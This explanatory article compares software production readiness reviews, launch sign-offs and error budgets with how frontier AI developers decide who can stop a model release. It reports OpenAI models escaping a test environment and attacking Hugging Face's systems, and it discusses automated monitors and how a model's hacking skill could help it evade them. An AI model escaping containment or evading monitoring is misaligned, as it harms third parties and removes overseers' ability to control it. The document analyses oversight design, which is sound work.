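# Production readiness reviews as a model for deciding whether to release frontier AI models

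## What a production readiness review is and how it can stop a launch

A production readiness review (PRR) is a structured check of whether a software service is fit to run for real users. People outside the team that built the service do the review, usually with a checklist. They ask how the service will behave under heavy load, how its operators will notice a fault and how fast they can undo a bad change. Google has published the fullest account of the practice, and other firms have adapted it. At some firms, the reviewer can stop the launch.

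Companies that build frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, face a similar decision each time they finish one. Somebody has to judge from tests and plans whether the model is fit for the public, usually while colleagues and customers wait for it. Software reviews are an obvious place to look for a design, because engineers have run them for more than twenty years and recorded some of what went wrong. The fit is far from perfect, because users notice an outage within minutes and engineers can often reverse the change behind it the same day. The harms people fear from AI models can be rarer, slower or much harder to see.

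### Site reliability engineering

The production readiness review is part of site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline in which engineers run large software services and are responsible for their reliability. SRE can also mean a site reliability engineer. The discipline began at Google in 2003, when Ben Treynor Sloss joined the company and took charge of a production team of seven.

In Google's *Introduction* to the subject, Treynor Sloss describes the arrangement he wanted to get away from. Most companies split the work between developers, who write a service, and operations staff, who keep it running. Developers benefit from shipping new features. Operations staff are on call for outages, and because roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, they prefer that the service not change. They therefore add launch reviews and gates, and developers respond by relabelling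 their launches as something smaller.

Google staffed operations with people who could have been developers. Between 50 and 60% of its site reliability engineers (SREs) came through the standard hiring process for software engineers, and the rest nearly met that standard and had rarer skills such as networking. Google also caps operational work at half of an SRE team's time, so that the team can spend the other half writing software that makes the service easier to run. An SRE who reviews a service can therefore read its code and argue with its developers on equal terms. Such people are hard to hire, and there have never been enough of them, which greatly affects their bargaining position.

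### The review, phase by phase

Google's *The Evolving SRE Engagement Model* presents the PRR as the condition for an SRE team to take over running a service from its developers. After the developers ask for the takeover, SRE considers how important the service is and whether a team has capacity for it. The two sides agree on staffing, and then the review begins. It covers the service's architecture, dependence on other services, monitoring, emergency response, capacity planning and performance, and how its owners make changes.

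In the engagement phase, SRE leaders choose a suitable team, and one to three engineers conduct the review. They meet with the developers to agree on a service level objective (SLO), a numerical target for reliability such as answering 99.9% of requests successfully. They also discuss which disruptive design changes the service may need and when training will happen. By the end, both sides should know what the review has to achieve before the SRE team will accept the service.

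Analysis is the first long stretch of work. The reviewers study the design and the code, consult other teams that know particular components, and draw up a checklist for this service in particular. Typical questions, in paraphrase, are:

- Does a single update change too much of the system in one go?
- Do requests from live users depend on a system that engineers built for slow batch jobs?
- Does the service report its errors to the central logs, including every condition that degrades an answer?
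- Does monitoring pick up each failure a user could see, and alert someone?

The reviewers also read the postmortems (written investigations of past incidents) and check what happened to the follow-up tasks. They use this information to estimate how much emergency work the service will require.

The analysis produces a list of shortcomings. In the improvement phase, the reviewers rank these by their importance for reliability, negotiate the ranking with the developers and agree on a plan. Both teams then carry out the plan, sometimes rewriting parts of the service. Google reports that this phase varies more than any other in length and effort, depending on how mature the service was at the start and how many engineers are available. Because the reviewers do some of the repairs themselves, they end up knowing the service far better than an examiner who only filled in a form would.

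Training comes next, because the whole SRE team will be on call for the service and only a few members have studied it. The reviewers teach the others, usually with the developers' help, through design overviews, close study of how particular requests travel through the system, and practical exercises. Then, during onboarding, the developers gradually hand over responsibility, including access rights and control over changes, while staying available as a backup. The SRE team keeps reviewing changes and proposing improvements for as long as it runs the service.

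Taking a service through the process required two or three SREs and typically lasted two or three quarters, and a team that wanted a review could expect to wait quarters for it to start. Google later reduced the work by building shared frameworks of ready-made code for logging, traffic control and similar tasks, which SREs had vetted in advance. A single SRE could usually take a service built on a framework through the process in one quarter. This saves time only if services are similar enough to share most of their parts.

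Google usually ran the simple form of the PRR after a service had launched. It considers this timing that form's main limitation, because by then a poor design choice is hard to undo. Its remedy was early engagement, in which SREs join at the design stage and stay through the build and launch. They might help set up a "dark launch", sending a copy of real traffic to the new service and discarding its responses, so that the team can see how it performs before any user relies on it.

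GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, holds the review before a change goes into production. Its *Production Readiness Review* describes the process as loosely following Google's. The author of a change writes a readiness document, and reviewers approve it once for each level of maturity: experimental, beta and generally available. The change goes into production only after approval, and the author remains responsible for putting it there. GitLab kept Google's questions, but a completed review does not oblige its infrastructure teams to take over on-call duty, which was the purpose of the review at Google.

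### The launch coordination engineer

At Google, engineers in a separate role, launch coordination engineer (LCE), carry out the check immediately before a launch. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* traces the role to the company's early years, when the engineering staff doubled every year and new teams were likely to repeat the mistakes of older ones. A few experienced engineers volunteered as advisers, wrote checklists on topics from domain names to when to consult a lawyer, and held "launch reviews" in the days or weeks before a product went out.

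Within two years the checklist had grown long and complicated. Inexperienced SREs were also sometimes too cautious, and Google feared that their negotiations with developers would slow launches. In 2004 SRE staffed a small full-time team of LCEs, who had to launch services quickly without the services failing, and make sure that any launch that did fail didn't take down other products.

A launch coordination engineer (LCE) audits a service against Google's reliability standards, names specific repairs, makes sure the teams keep making progress and signs off on launches that he or she judges safe. Each question on the checklist leads to a task. If the service stores data permanently, the developers must set up backups; if a user could abuse it, they must limit the rate of requests. The questions look simple, but a new LCE needs about six months of training to understand them fully.

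Google describes the launch of a Christmas website, made with the North American Aerospace Defense Command, on which children could follow Santa Claus across a map of the world. The launch date could not be moved. On Christmas Eve 2011, the service that supplied the satellite images received more than a million requests a second, 25 times its normal peak traffic. The engineers had prepared switches to turn off parts of the site if it threatened Google's other services. A reviewer's power to postpone is of little use when the date is fixed, so the outcome of such a launch depends almost entirely on preparation.

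LCEs worked much faster than the engineers who conducted PRRs. One LCE took 350 launches through the checklist in 3.5 years, or about two a week. The team averaged five engineers over that period, so Google infers that it handled more than 1,500 launches in total. A much shorter checklist for low-risk launches helped them keep this pace. An LCE working this fast can't study a service as closely as a PRR team that spends six months on one, and has to rely heavily on the developers' answers and on knowing what usually breaks. Even this lighter process became a burden, and Google admits that by 2009 the difficulty of launching a small new service there had become "a legend".

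### Refusing to run a service, refusing to sign

A gate is a point that a release cannot pass until it meets stated conditions and a named person or body agrees. A gate works only if someone has stop authority, which is the power to prevent or halt a release rather than just advise against it. At Google, this authority has three separate sources: a site reliability engineering (SRE) team can decline to run the service, a launch coordination engineer (LCE) can withhold sign-off, and releases can be frozen when a service has used up its error budget.

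In an interview with Murphy (*In Conversation*), Treynor Sloss explains how SREs come to refuse to run a service. SREs may transfer freely between teams, so he tells developers that if they build a system that is miserable to operate, the SREs will leave and he will let them, and that once too few remain, the developers will get the operational work back. He describes the PRR as a way of institutionalising this response, since it lets SREs examine a system before they commit to running it.

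If SREs refuse to support a service, its developers can still launch it and run it themselves. Many teams at Google do this, because the company has too few SREs for every service and many services do not need high reliability. But a team that launches a fragile service will have to answer its alarms in the middle of the night, so it has a reason to fix the service first. The threat of refusal works because outages burden whoever operates the system, and it would do little to prevent failures that don't affect the operators.

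Withholding sign-off comes closer to a veto, though it is hard to say how close. Google calls its LCEs both gatekeepers and nonpartisan advisers. Because they belong to SRE, the company rewards them for putting reliability ahead of other concerns. But their duties included telling others what was likely to fail when a team cut corners to launch sooner, so some launches evidently went ahead with known shortcuts. Google reports how many launches LCEs processed but not how many they refused. It also does not say who could order an override, a senior person's decision to release despite the reviewer's objection. Without those facts, an outsider cannot tell how often the approval was a real decision and how often it was a ceremonial sign-off, a recorded approval that nobody could realistically have refused.

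Three other Google engineers, Warner, Shipitsyn and Quinito (2019), accept in *Creating a Production Launch Plan* that a committed date sometimes makes a launch unavoidable even after the planners have found significant problems. They also warn that launch planning has less budget and less power to change anything without managers who will defend it. Part of their remedy is to give the launch plan, and every item in it, a named owner who is answerable for it. Where possible, someone else should carry out the item so that its owner is free to verify the work.

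### Error budgets and release freezes

Refusing to run a service and refusing to sign both depend on someone's opinion of it. Google's engineers devised the error budget to settle such disagreements with a number. The budget is the amount of failure a service may have in a period before new releases stop, and it equals one minus the SLO, the service's reliability target. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, product managers set the target, and a monitoring system that neither side controls measures actual performance. Developers may release while some budget remains.

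A service with a target of 99.9% availability over 28 days can be completely down for about 40 minutes in that period, which is 0.1% of 40,320 minutes. Partial failures count in proportion, so an hour in which half of all requests fail uses up 30 of those minutes. Large services are rarely down everywhere at once, so their engineers usually count requests instead of minutes. With the same target, a service that handles a million requests in the period can fail a thousand of them.

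In Datadog's talk *Solving reliability fears with service level objectives* (2018), two Google engineers worked through an example of how a team uses up such a budget. Their 30-day window allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. A faulty release reaches half of the servers before anyone notices, causing the equivalent of 30 minutes of total outage. The team responds by trying new releases on a smaller share of servers for longer. The next faulty release reaches only 20% of them and uses 12 minutes of the budget, leaving about one minute. SREs and developers then investigate together and pause feature releases until the first failure drops out of the 30-day window. With a 28-day window, the same two failures would have exceeded the budget.

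*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) is a template, published by Google, for the rule that governs a release freeze. It is written for an imaginary online game. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its target. The two standing exceptions are security fixes and P0 issues, which are bugs so urgent that everyone drops other work. Nobody has a general power under the policy to grant more exceptions. If people disagree about the calculation or the action the policy requires, the chief technology officer decides. On a natural reading, then, anyone who wants to release during a freeze has to persuade the chief technology officer, because neither the head of product nor the SRE team can approve the release alone.

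Teams inside Google differ in how strictly they freeze releases when a service uses up its error budget. Roth (2015), in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, describes a quarterly budget. Once it is used up, only critical bug fixes go out until the quarter ends. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes a monthly budget for most services, and its freeze also exempts urgent security fixes and fixes for whatever caused the errors. Google Cloud (2018) describes the freeze as a last resort.

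The loosest version is in Tipton and Bramley's *Applying the Escalation Policy* (2018), which tests one Google SRE team's written policy on hypothetical cases. In the first, a fault in another team's system makes half of all requests fail for an hour. That uses 70% of a 30-day error budget, and routine errors push the total over the limit. Releases still continue if the SREs judge that such a fault is rare or that the repair has dealt with it. If the same outage has no known cause, SRE pauses feature releases after a week, until the outage falls outside the window or someone finds the cause. If the 90-day budget is also used up and the cause is still unknown, SRE escalates to executives and asks for more engineers. Tipton and Bramley acknowledge that the policy favours development speed.

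Roth says developers accept this because they agreed to the number beforehand, so an SRE who says no can point to it instead of defending a personal judgement. Treynor Sloss told Murphy that SREs only measure and enforce. They would be bad at assessing how well a feature was tested, because developers know far more about that. He had not foreseen one useful effect, which is that a developer with a launch due next week has good reason to object when a colleague wants to ship something half-tested today, since the colleague's failure could use up the budget for both.

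An error budget relies on SREs having the authority to stop launches, as Google notes in *Embracing Risk*. Treynor Sloss concedes in the *Introduction* that developers might not accept a freeze unless their own managers order it. Treynor Sloss also insists that a team that has missed its reliability target cannot change that target retroactively. But Google allows a team that is struggling to launch features to loosen its target, which enlarges the budget. The two positions are compatible only if the team changes its target outside a freeze.

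The usual error budget rule is impractical after a very large failure. At a 2019 conference, in *Learn How to Apply SRE Outside of Engineering with Dave Rensin*, an questioner asked Rensin, then a senior director of engineering at Google, about an outage at Google's cloud business that the questioner put at 50 times the budget. Under the usual rule, Google would have had to freeze features for years. Rensin replied that in such cases Google "declares bankruptcy", meaning that it writes off the overrun and seriously investigates how it built a system that could fail for so long. The engineers in the Datadog talk added that when a service repeatedly misses its target, SRE may negotiate to stop supporting it, leaving the developers to run it themselves.

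The budget also treats all failures as equivalent, although Google's own engineers know they are not. Treynor Sloss holds that 100% is the wrong reliability target for almost everything, with exceptions such as pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. *Embracing Risk* compares two faults in an address-book application, one that sometimes leaves a profile picture blank and one that shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both might produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider it right to take the whole service down while fixing the second. An error budget also freezes later releases only after users have suffered the failures, which is reasonable when a failure means that a web page does not load.

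### How a frontier model reaches its users

Developers train a frontier model by running software that adjusts an enormous set of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line, so a reviewer mostly has to find out what the model does by trying it, whereas an SRE can read a service's code and see that it has no backup.

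A test of this kind is called an evaluation. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a practice computer network. Others measure what it tends to do, such as how often it gives in to a user who keeps asking for something harmful. Some developers publish capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say a model needs stronger protections. The protections, called safeguards, include trained refusals, classifiers that detect misuse, monitoring, and limits on who has access. Deciding to release a model means accepting the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place.

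The developer's own staff and systems often use the model before anyone else does. This internal deployment can last weeks or months, while engineers use the model to write code or help with research. A review held only before the public launch would come too late to prevent problems during that period.

A limited preview may follow, in which chosen customers or outside testers get access and the developer watches how they use the model. General release opens it to anyone who signs up, through an app or through an interface that other companies build into their own products. In a staged release, the developer opens access to more users in steps and makes a check at each step. This practice is familiar in software engineering. Warner and colleagues describe a formal ladder at Google that runs from early access preview through alpha and beta to general availability, and they advise pausing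 to look at the results as the share of users grows from 1% to 2%, 5% and 10%. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can still restrict or withdraw it after general release, but a company that publishes the weights for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

Developers commonly release a model with a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Most people outside the company first see this evidence after the company has decided to release the model.

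## Choosing who can stop a model release

AI companies differ in who decides whether to release a model, whose advice that person has to hear first and what happens if he or she ignores it.

A review is advisory if the reviewer's findings go to someone else who decides whether to release the model, and blocking if the release needs the reviewer's agreement. The difference matters most when the reviewer objects, but it also matters when the review isn't finished by the planned release date. The company can then still release the model on time if the review is advisory, but has to wait if it is blocking.

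### The case against a veto

In *Production Readiness Reviews*, Alves (2025) draws on experience running these reviews at several companies to argue that they should be advisory. The developers fill in a document about their system, and reviewers from outside the team, ideally two, study it. The two sides meet two to four times. The reviewers then present a list of risks, rating how critical each one is and suggesting a remedy, and email the outcome to the developers and their managers. The developers generally decide whether to act on the findings.

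At the first meeting, Alves tells the developers that the reviewers are not gatekeepers, because the reviewers learn most of what they know from the developers' answers. A team that feels threatened may hide risks so as not to fail. When Alves's reviewers asked how a team had chosen its timeouts (how long a service waits for another one to answer before giving up), the developers very often admitted that they had kept the software's default, and the question often led them to change it. They would have had less reason to admit to keeping the default if the reviewers could have cancelled their launch.

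A veto also gives a reviewer a reason to be too cautious, because people blame reviewers for launches that go wrong but rarely credit them for launches that go well. Google worried about this with its inexperienced SREs. Developers may also look less hard for faults in their own work if approving it is someone else's job.

An argument about competition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also counts against an unconditional veto. If one developer stops to add protections while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its chance to do useful safety research. A reviewer who considers only the danger from one model might therefore refuse a release that would leave the world slightly safer. Anthropic says this situation has not arisen yet. But any developer can use the same argument to excuse almost any release, so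 it matters a great deal who may rely on it.

### Why advice may not be enough

The argument about candour is somewhat weaker for AI models than for software services. Reviewers can test a model themselves, so they depend less on a questionnaire. They still need help from the developers, who know what went wrong during training and which odd behaviours their colleagues have noticed. But a company can encourage staff to speak up without giving up the veto, for example by letting them report concerns anonymously or by showing the full risk assessment to many employees who would recognise an omission.

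Alves also kept a way to stop a launch. On very rare occasions, the reviewers concluded that a system should not go live until its developers had redesigned much of it. They then went directly to the team's managers and raised the problem without assigning blame, as engineers do in postmortems. The managers therefore held the real power to stop a launch. Giving them that power is reasonable if they soon feel the effects of a bad decision, as they usually do when software fails in front of customers. But a manager who releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon may not find out for years, and might never learn that the model played a part.

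The people who review AI models also don't bear the consequences of a bad launch the way an on-call engineer does. Alves once worked on an on-call team that, like Google's SREs, reviewed every service before agreeing to handle its incidents around the clock. Most victims of serious misuse of an AI model would be people outside the company. A developer could make its reviewers and product managers share the work of responding to misuse after a launch. This would teach them about the frequent, smaller failures but do little to prepare them for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

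A veto is therefore most justified for the few risks that are both severe and irreversible, because the decision-maker won't have the chance to learn from smaller failures first. For ordinary faults, such as a model that gives too many wrong answers, an advisory review is little burden and keeps developers talking openly to reviewers. A company could use both, preferably with different people in each role, since developers are unlikely to confide in an adviser who can also cancel their launch.

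### Overrides, committees and appointments

How much a reviewer's objection counts also depends on how hard it is to override. Overriding is easiest when a senior executive can do it in a conversation that nobody writes down. A company can make it harder by requiring the executive to put the reasons in writing and send them to the board with the reviewer's objection. The board can stop the release only if it receives these documents beforehand. After the release, it can only order the company to withdraw the model, which is impossible if the company has published the weights.

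The company also has to choose between one reviewer and a committee. A committee can cover more subjects, such as biology, computer security and the model's tendencies to deceive. But Alves advises against large groups of reviewers because they are hard to assemble, take longer and find it harder to agree on the risks. It is also harder to hold ten people responsible for a decision than one. One solution is to have a committee assess the evidence and a named owner make the decision, although this makes the committee advisory.

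Appointments and reporting lines can weaken even a formal veto. If the executive who wants to launch a model also appoints its reviewer, sets the reviewer's pay and can replace them, refusing puts the reviewer's pay and job at risk. The board could appoint the reviewer instead, or dismissal could at least require the board's approval.

### OpenAI: the group advises and leadership decides

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a committee of leaders from different parts of the company, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews releases for severe risks. Staff send the group a report on what a model can do and, if the model has reached a capability threshold, a second report on its safeguards. The group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. It aims to make its demands as targeted and undisruptive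 as possible. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.

OpenAI writes that the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning that leadership can decide on a release without the group's advice. Leadership also appoints the group's members, for renewable one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. Rotation brings in fresh opinions, but each new chair will need time to learn the job, as Google's launch coordination engineers did.

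OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can review leadership's decisions and demand reports. The board itself can reverse a decision. OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary, with limits for very sensitive information. But the framework doesn't oblige leadership to tell the committee or the public when it rejects the group's advice, so the committee might learn of an override only if it asked.

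OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, refers to the same rules for release decisions. It does require a written justification for treating a model's risk as acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This record is useful because a later reviewer can check whether those conditions have occurred. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversees these risks for European purposes.

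OpenAI has adopted a much stricter default for work inside the company than for releases, which can go ahead before the advisory group finishes its review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch its more capable models during training and testing with tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The arrangement resembles on-call duty, since the researchers have to answer alarms about their own experiments. OpenAI does not say whether a more senior person can order the work to continue.

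### The dispute over OpenAI's arrangements

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recommends in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that OpenAI remove leadership's ability to override the advisory group. OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

The change would turn an advisory review into a blocking one, but leadership would still control appointments. An executive who disliked the group's refusals could pick a different chair the following year. For the reform to work, someone else, perhaps the board's committee, would have to choose the members. A smaller change would let leadership keep the decision but require it to send every rejected recommendation to the committee before the release. One person would still be answerable for the decision, and the board would know about any disagreement while it could still act.

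It is unclear how much power the committee already has. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, writes that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions, including halting model releases. The April 2025 framework gives the committee itself only the power to review decisions and ask for reports. The framework predates the restructuring, which may explain the difference. But if the committee uses an approval right only in exceptional cases, that right is closer to a power of reversal than to a gate, because a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in.

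Leaders who have the power to override may also choose not to use it, and they can be cautious on their own initiative. OpenAI pulled its planned release of GPT-6.1 in September 2026 after widespread security worries, according to Hale (2026), *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

A separate dispute concerns OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. This was weeks after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI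 described the change as streamlining before its planned stock market flotation.

OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The outlet admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, but noted that the *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report and that nobody disputed the division of the work among senior staff.

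Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether people who work on separate risks under one head of safety still count as a team. On either account, the same people decide on a release, since the Safety Advisory Group's role was only advisory before July and still is. The reorganisation could still affect the quality of that advice. Constantin worried that no single team would understand how all the risks interact. For instance, a model's skill at hacking could help it evade the monitoring meant to prevent other kinds of harm. A specialist on one risk could miss this unless Jain or the advisory group combines the specialists' findings.

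OpenAI may soon change the rules themselves. On 18 August, it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was already rewriting it. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published a new version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September) still used the existing version to judge the company's new model, Astra, and placed the model at "Critical", the higher of the framework's two capability thresholds for hacking. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) describes safeguards such as sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment) and monitoring.

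In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but events happened in a different order. The existing text requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused some training in August and set out safeguards for Astra in September, but under a framework it had already said was due for replacement. Proposed changes to the framework go through the usual process, in which the advisory group recommends and leadership decides. An executive who finds a rule inconvenient can therefore try to change it instead of overriding the reviewer. At Google, Treynor Sloss's ban on retroactive changes to reliability targets guards against a similar problem.

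### Anthropic: two people decide

Anthropic gives the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the company's safety policy. Under version 3.4 of the policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic's experts assess the dangers of its models and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. Under the policy's governance section, the officer's duties also include approving relevant development and deployment decisions.

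The policy seems to require both the chief executive and the officer to agree, which would give the officer a veto that OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two, and it doesn't say who appoints the officer, who can dismiss them, or who they report to. The veto is weaker if the chief executive can replace the officer.

After approving a Risk Report, the two promptly send it to the board, along with their decision and the internal feedback. The board sees any staff criticism of the report without having to ask for it, but only after the decision. They send the same material to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with each new model, so it can release a model between reports.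 If that model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company publishes a separate analysis of its risks. The policy does not require the board to approve that analysis.

The board and the trust both have to approve the Risk Report themselves only when a marginal risk argument plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This argument says that a company's models add relatively little danger to what other developers' models already create. Requiring more approvals for it is sensible, because it is the argument that a company under competitive pressure is most likely to find convincing. OpenAI also allows itself to weaken its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without them. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it does not need approval from any additional person. It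 must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic's policy doesn't say who judges whether the marginal risk argument played a major role. If the chief executive and the officer do, they can avoid a vote by treating the argument as secondary. The policy requires an outside review if the public version of a report on a highly capable model omits too much, and the officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can each make that finding. Anthropic could likewise let any of the four find that the marginal risk argument played a major role.

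The trust gained several powers in April 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) list of policy changes. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic must get its approval for the choice of reviewers and brief it regularly. Apart from its vote on marginal risk, none of these powers lets the trust stop a release directly. Its influence over who sits on the board is slower and less direct. Changes to the policy need approval from the board, which must first consult the trust, so the chief executive and the officer cannot make them on their own.

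Anthropic also has arrangements that address Alves's concern about candour. At least 200 employees receive the complete Risk Report, and staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously and can choose a recipient other than the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly summary of these reports. These measures make it harder for one team to hide a risk from everyone else, but they help only if employees notice a problem and believe that the company will protect them.

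### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

As written, the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* comes closest to a blocking review. If a model reached one of the company's capability thresholds, a corporate governance body had to accept its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before general release. The framework named three internal councils, two at Google DeepMind and one at Google, as examples of bodies that could review the company's response to such a model. Because the councils belong to the company that wants to release the model, their independence depends largely on who sits on them.

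Meta and Microsoft both gave the release decision to senior managers in the frameworks they published in February 2025. At Meta, research and product teams assessed the remaining risk, with help from reviewers in other fields where needed, and a leadership team could approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates received a recommendation and the test results, then made the final decision. In the framework it published in August 2025, xAI said it intended to make a particular person responsible for each major risk, but was much less clear about who decided on a release.

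The table compares the six arrangements. "Unclear" means that the company's framework leaves the role uncertain for individual releases.

| Developer | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can override | Who learns of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Leadership can reject the group's advice; the board can reverse leadership's decision | Board committee can review decisions and demand reports; staff can request a summary |
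| Anthropic | Internal experts, with feedback from colleagues | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role | No stated procedure | Board and trust, promptly after approval of a Risk Report |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Staff who prepare the safety case | Corporate governance body | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta (February 2025) | Research and product teams, with other reviewers as needed | Leadership team | Unclear | Unclear |
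| Microsoft (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI (August 2025) | Unclear, though each major risk was to have an owner | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

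## Deciding which changes need review, and when

A reviewer with a veto can't stop a change that nobody sends for review. Any company that requires reviews has to define which changes need one and when, and someone has to apply that definition to each change.

### How Google sorted its launches

Google defines a launch as any new code that makes an externally visible change to an application. By that definition, it sometimes makes up to 70 launches a week. Its small team of launch coordination engineers (LCEs) could not have studied every launch closely, so it identified kinds of launch that were very unlikely to cause trouble. For example, a feature counted as low risk if it needed no new program on Google's servers and increased traffic by less than 10%. The LCEs used an almost trivial checklist for low-risk launches, and by 2008 such launches made up 30% of their reviews.

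Both conditions are quick to check and suit the failures Google's reviewers mainly worried about, since a new program may crash and extra traffic may overload a service. They are a poor guide to other kinds of harm. For example, a small feature could meet both conditions and still show one user's private contacts to another.

The light checklist also helped keep engineers in the process, since Google found that they tend to sidestep a review they consider burdensome or pointless, especially when rushing to finish. For a time, adding a question to the launch checklist required a vice president's approval. LCEs now expect every question to have a good justification, ideally a past launch disaster. Favoring questions based on past disasters is a sensible way to keep a checklist short when a company has hundreds of launches to learn from. It would work badly for AI models, because some of the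 worst harms that reviewers want to prevent have never happened.

Several Google product teams went further and built feature flag frameworks, which switch on a new feature for a small share of users and can switch it off without affecting anything else. Google made these frameworks robust enough that most changes delivered through them needed no LCE. In effect, it reviewed the delivery system once instead of each change. This approach is safe only if the delivery system limits the damage from a bad change, whatever the change contains.

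### When a minor change causes a major failure

CrowdStrike, a security company, sent two kinds of update to the Windows computers it protected. It tested new versions of its program extensively and released them in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It also sent small data files that specified which suspicious behaviour the program should look for. The company had to keep up with attackers, so it sent these files to all customers at once after an automated check.

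On 19 July 2024, one of the files crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published that August, found that the file's format had 21 fields but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so the mismatch had done no harm. The July file required a specific value there, so the program tried to read a value that did not exist and crashed. The automated checker missed the problem because it assumed the program would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could no longer start properly and needed repair by hand.

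Google made a similar mistake in its cloud business. According to its incident report, engineers added a feature on 29 May 2025 to the system that checks whether customers' requests are authorised and within their limits. They released the code region by region, but the faulty part would run only after a particular kind of policy change, so the staged release never tested it. On 12 June, a policy change containing blank fields entered the database and spread around the world within seconds. The new code couldn't handle the blanks, and the system crashed in every region. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code about 40 minutes after the outage began, although one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Google concluded that a feature flag, which the new code lacked, would have allowed it to catch the fault before the code reached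 customers.

In both cases, the company was much more careful with new code than with new data, because data changes constantly and most changes are harmless. But this distinction did not account for how quickly a change could reach everyone or how hard the damage would be to repair. If CrowdStrike had ranked its updates by those two criteria, its data files would have been among the riskiest. It has since begun releasing them in stages and giving customers more control over when they arrive.

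### Prompts and labels

AI developers can also change a product greatly without changing the model. For example, they can edit the system prompt, the written instructions they place before a user's conversation. Editing one sentence of it can alter the model's behaviour for every user at once.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation and bypassed its review process for prompt changes. It promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, started publishing its prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

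In July, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI said the underlying model was not responsible and blamed an update to separate code, which had put old instructions back into use for 16 hours. One of them told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who were "politically correct". If xAI's account is right, a review that applied only to new models would have missed both this incident and the one in May. xAI already required review of prompt edits in May, but an employee got around it. A check on prompt edits alone might not have covered the July change, because the instructions came back through a code update.

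A developer can also exempt a whole model by how it describes the model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was "not a frontier model". Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, argued the following month that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than OpenAI's o3 and introduced no new way of interacting with users.

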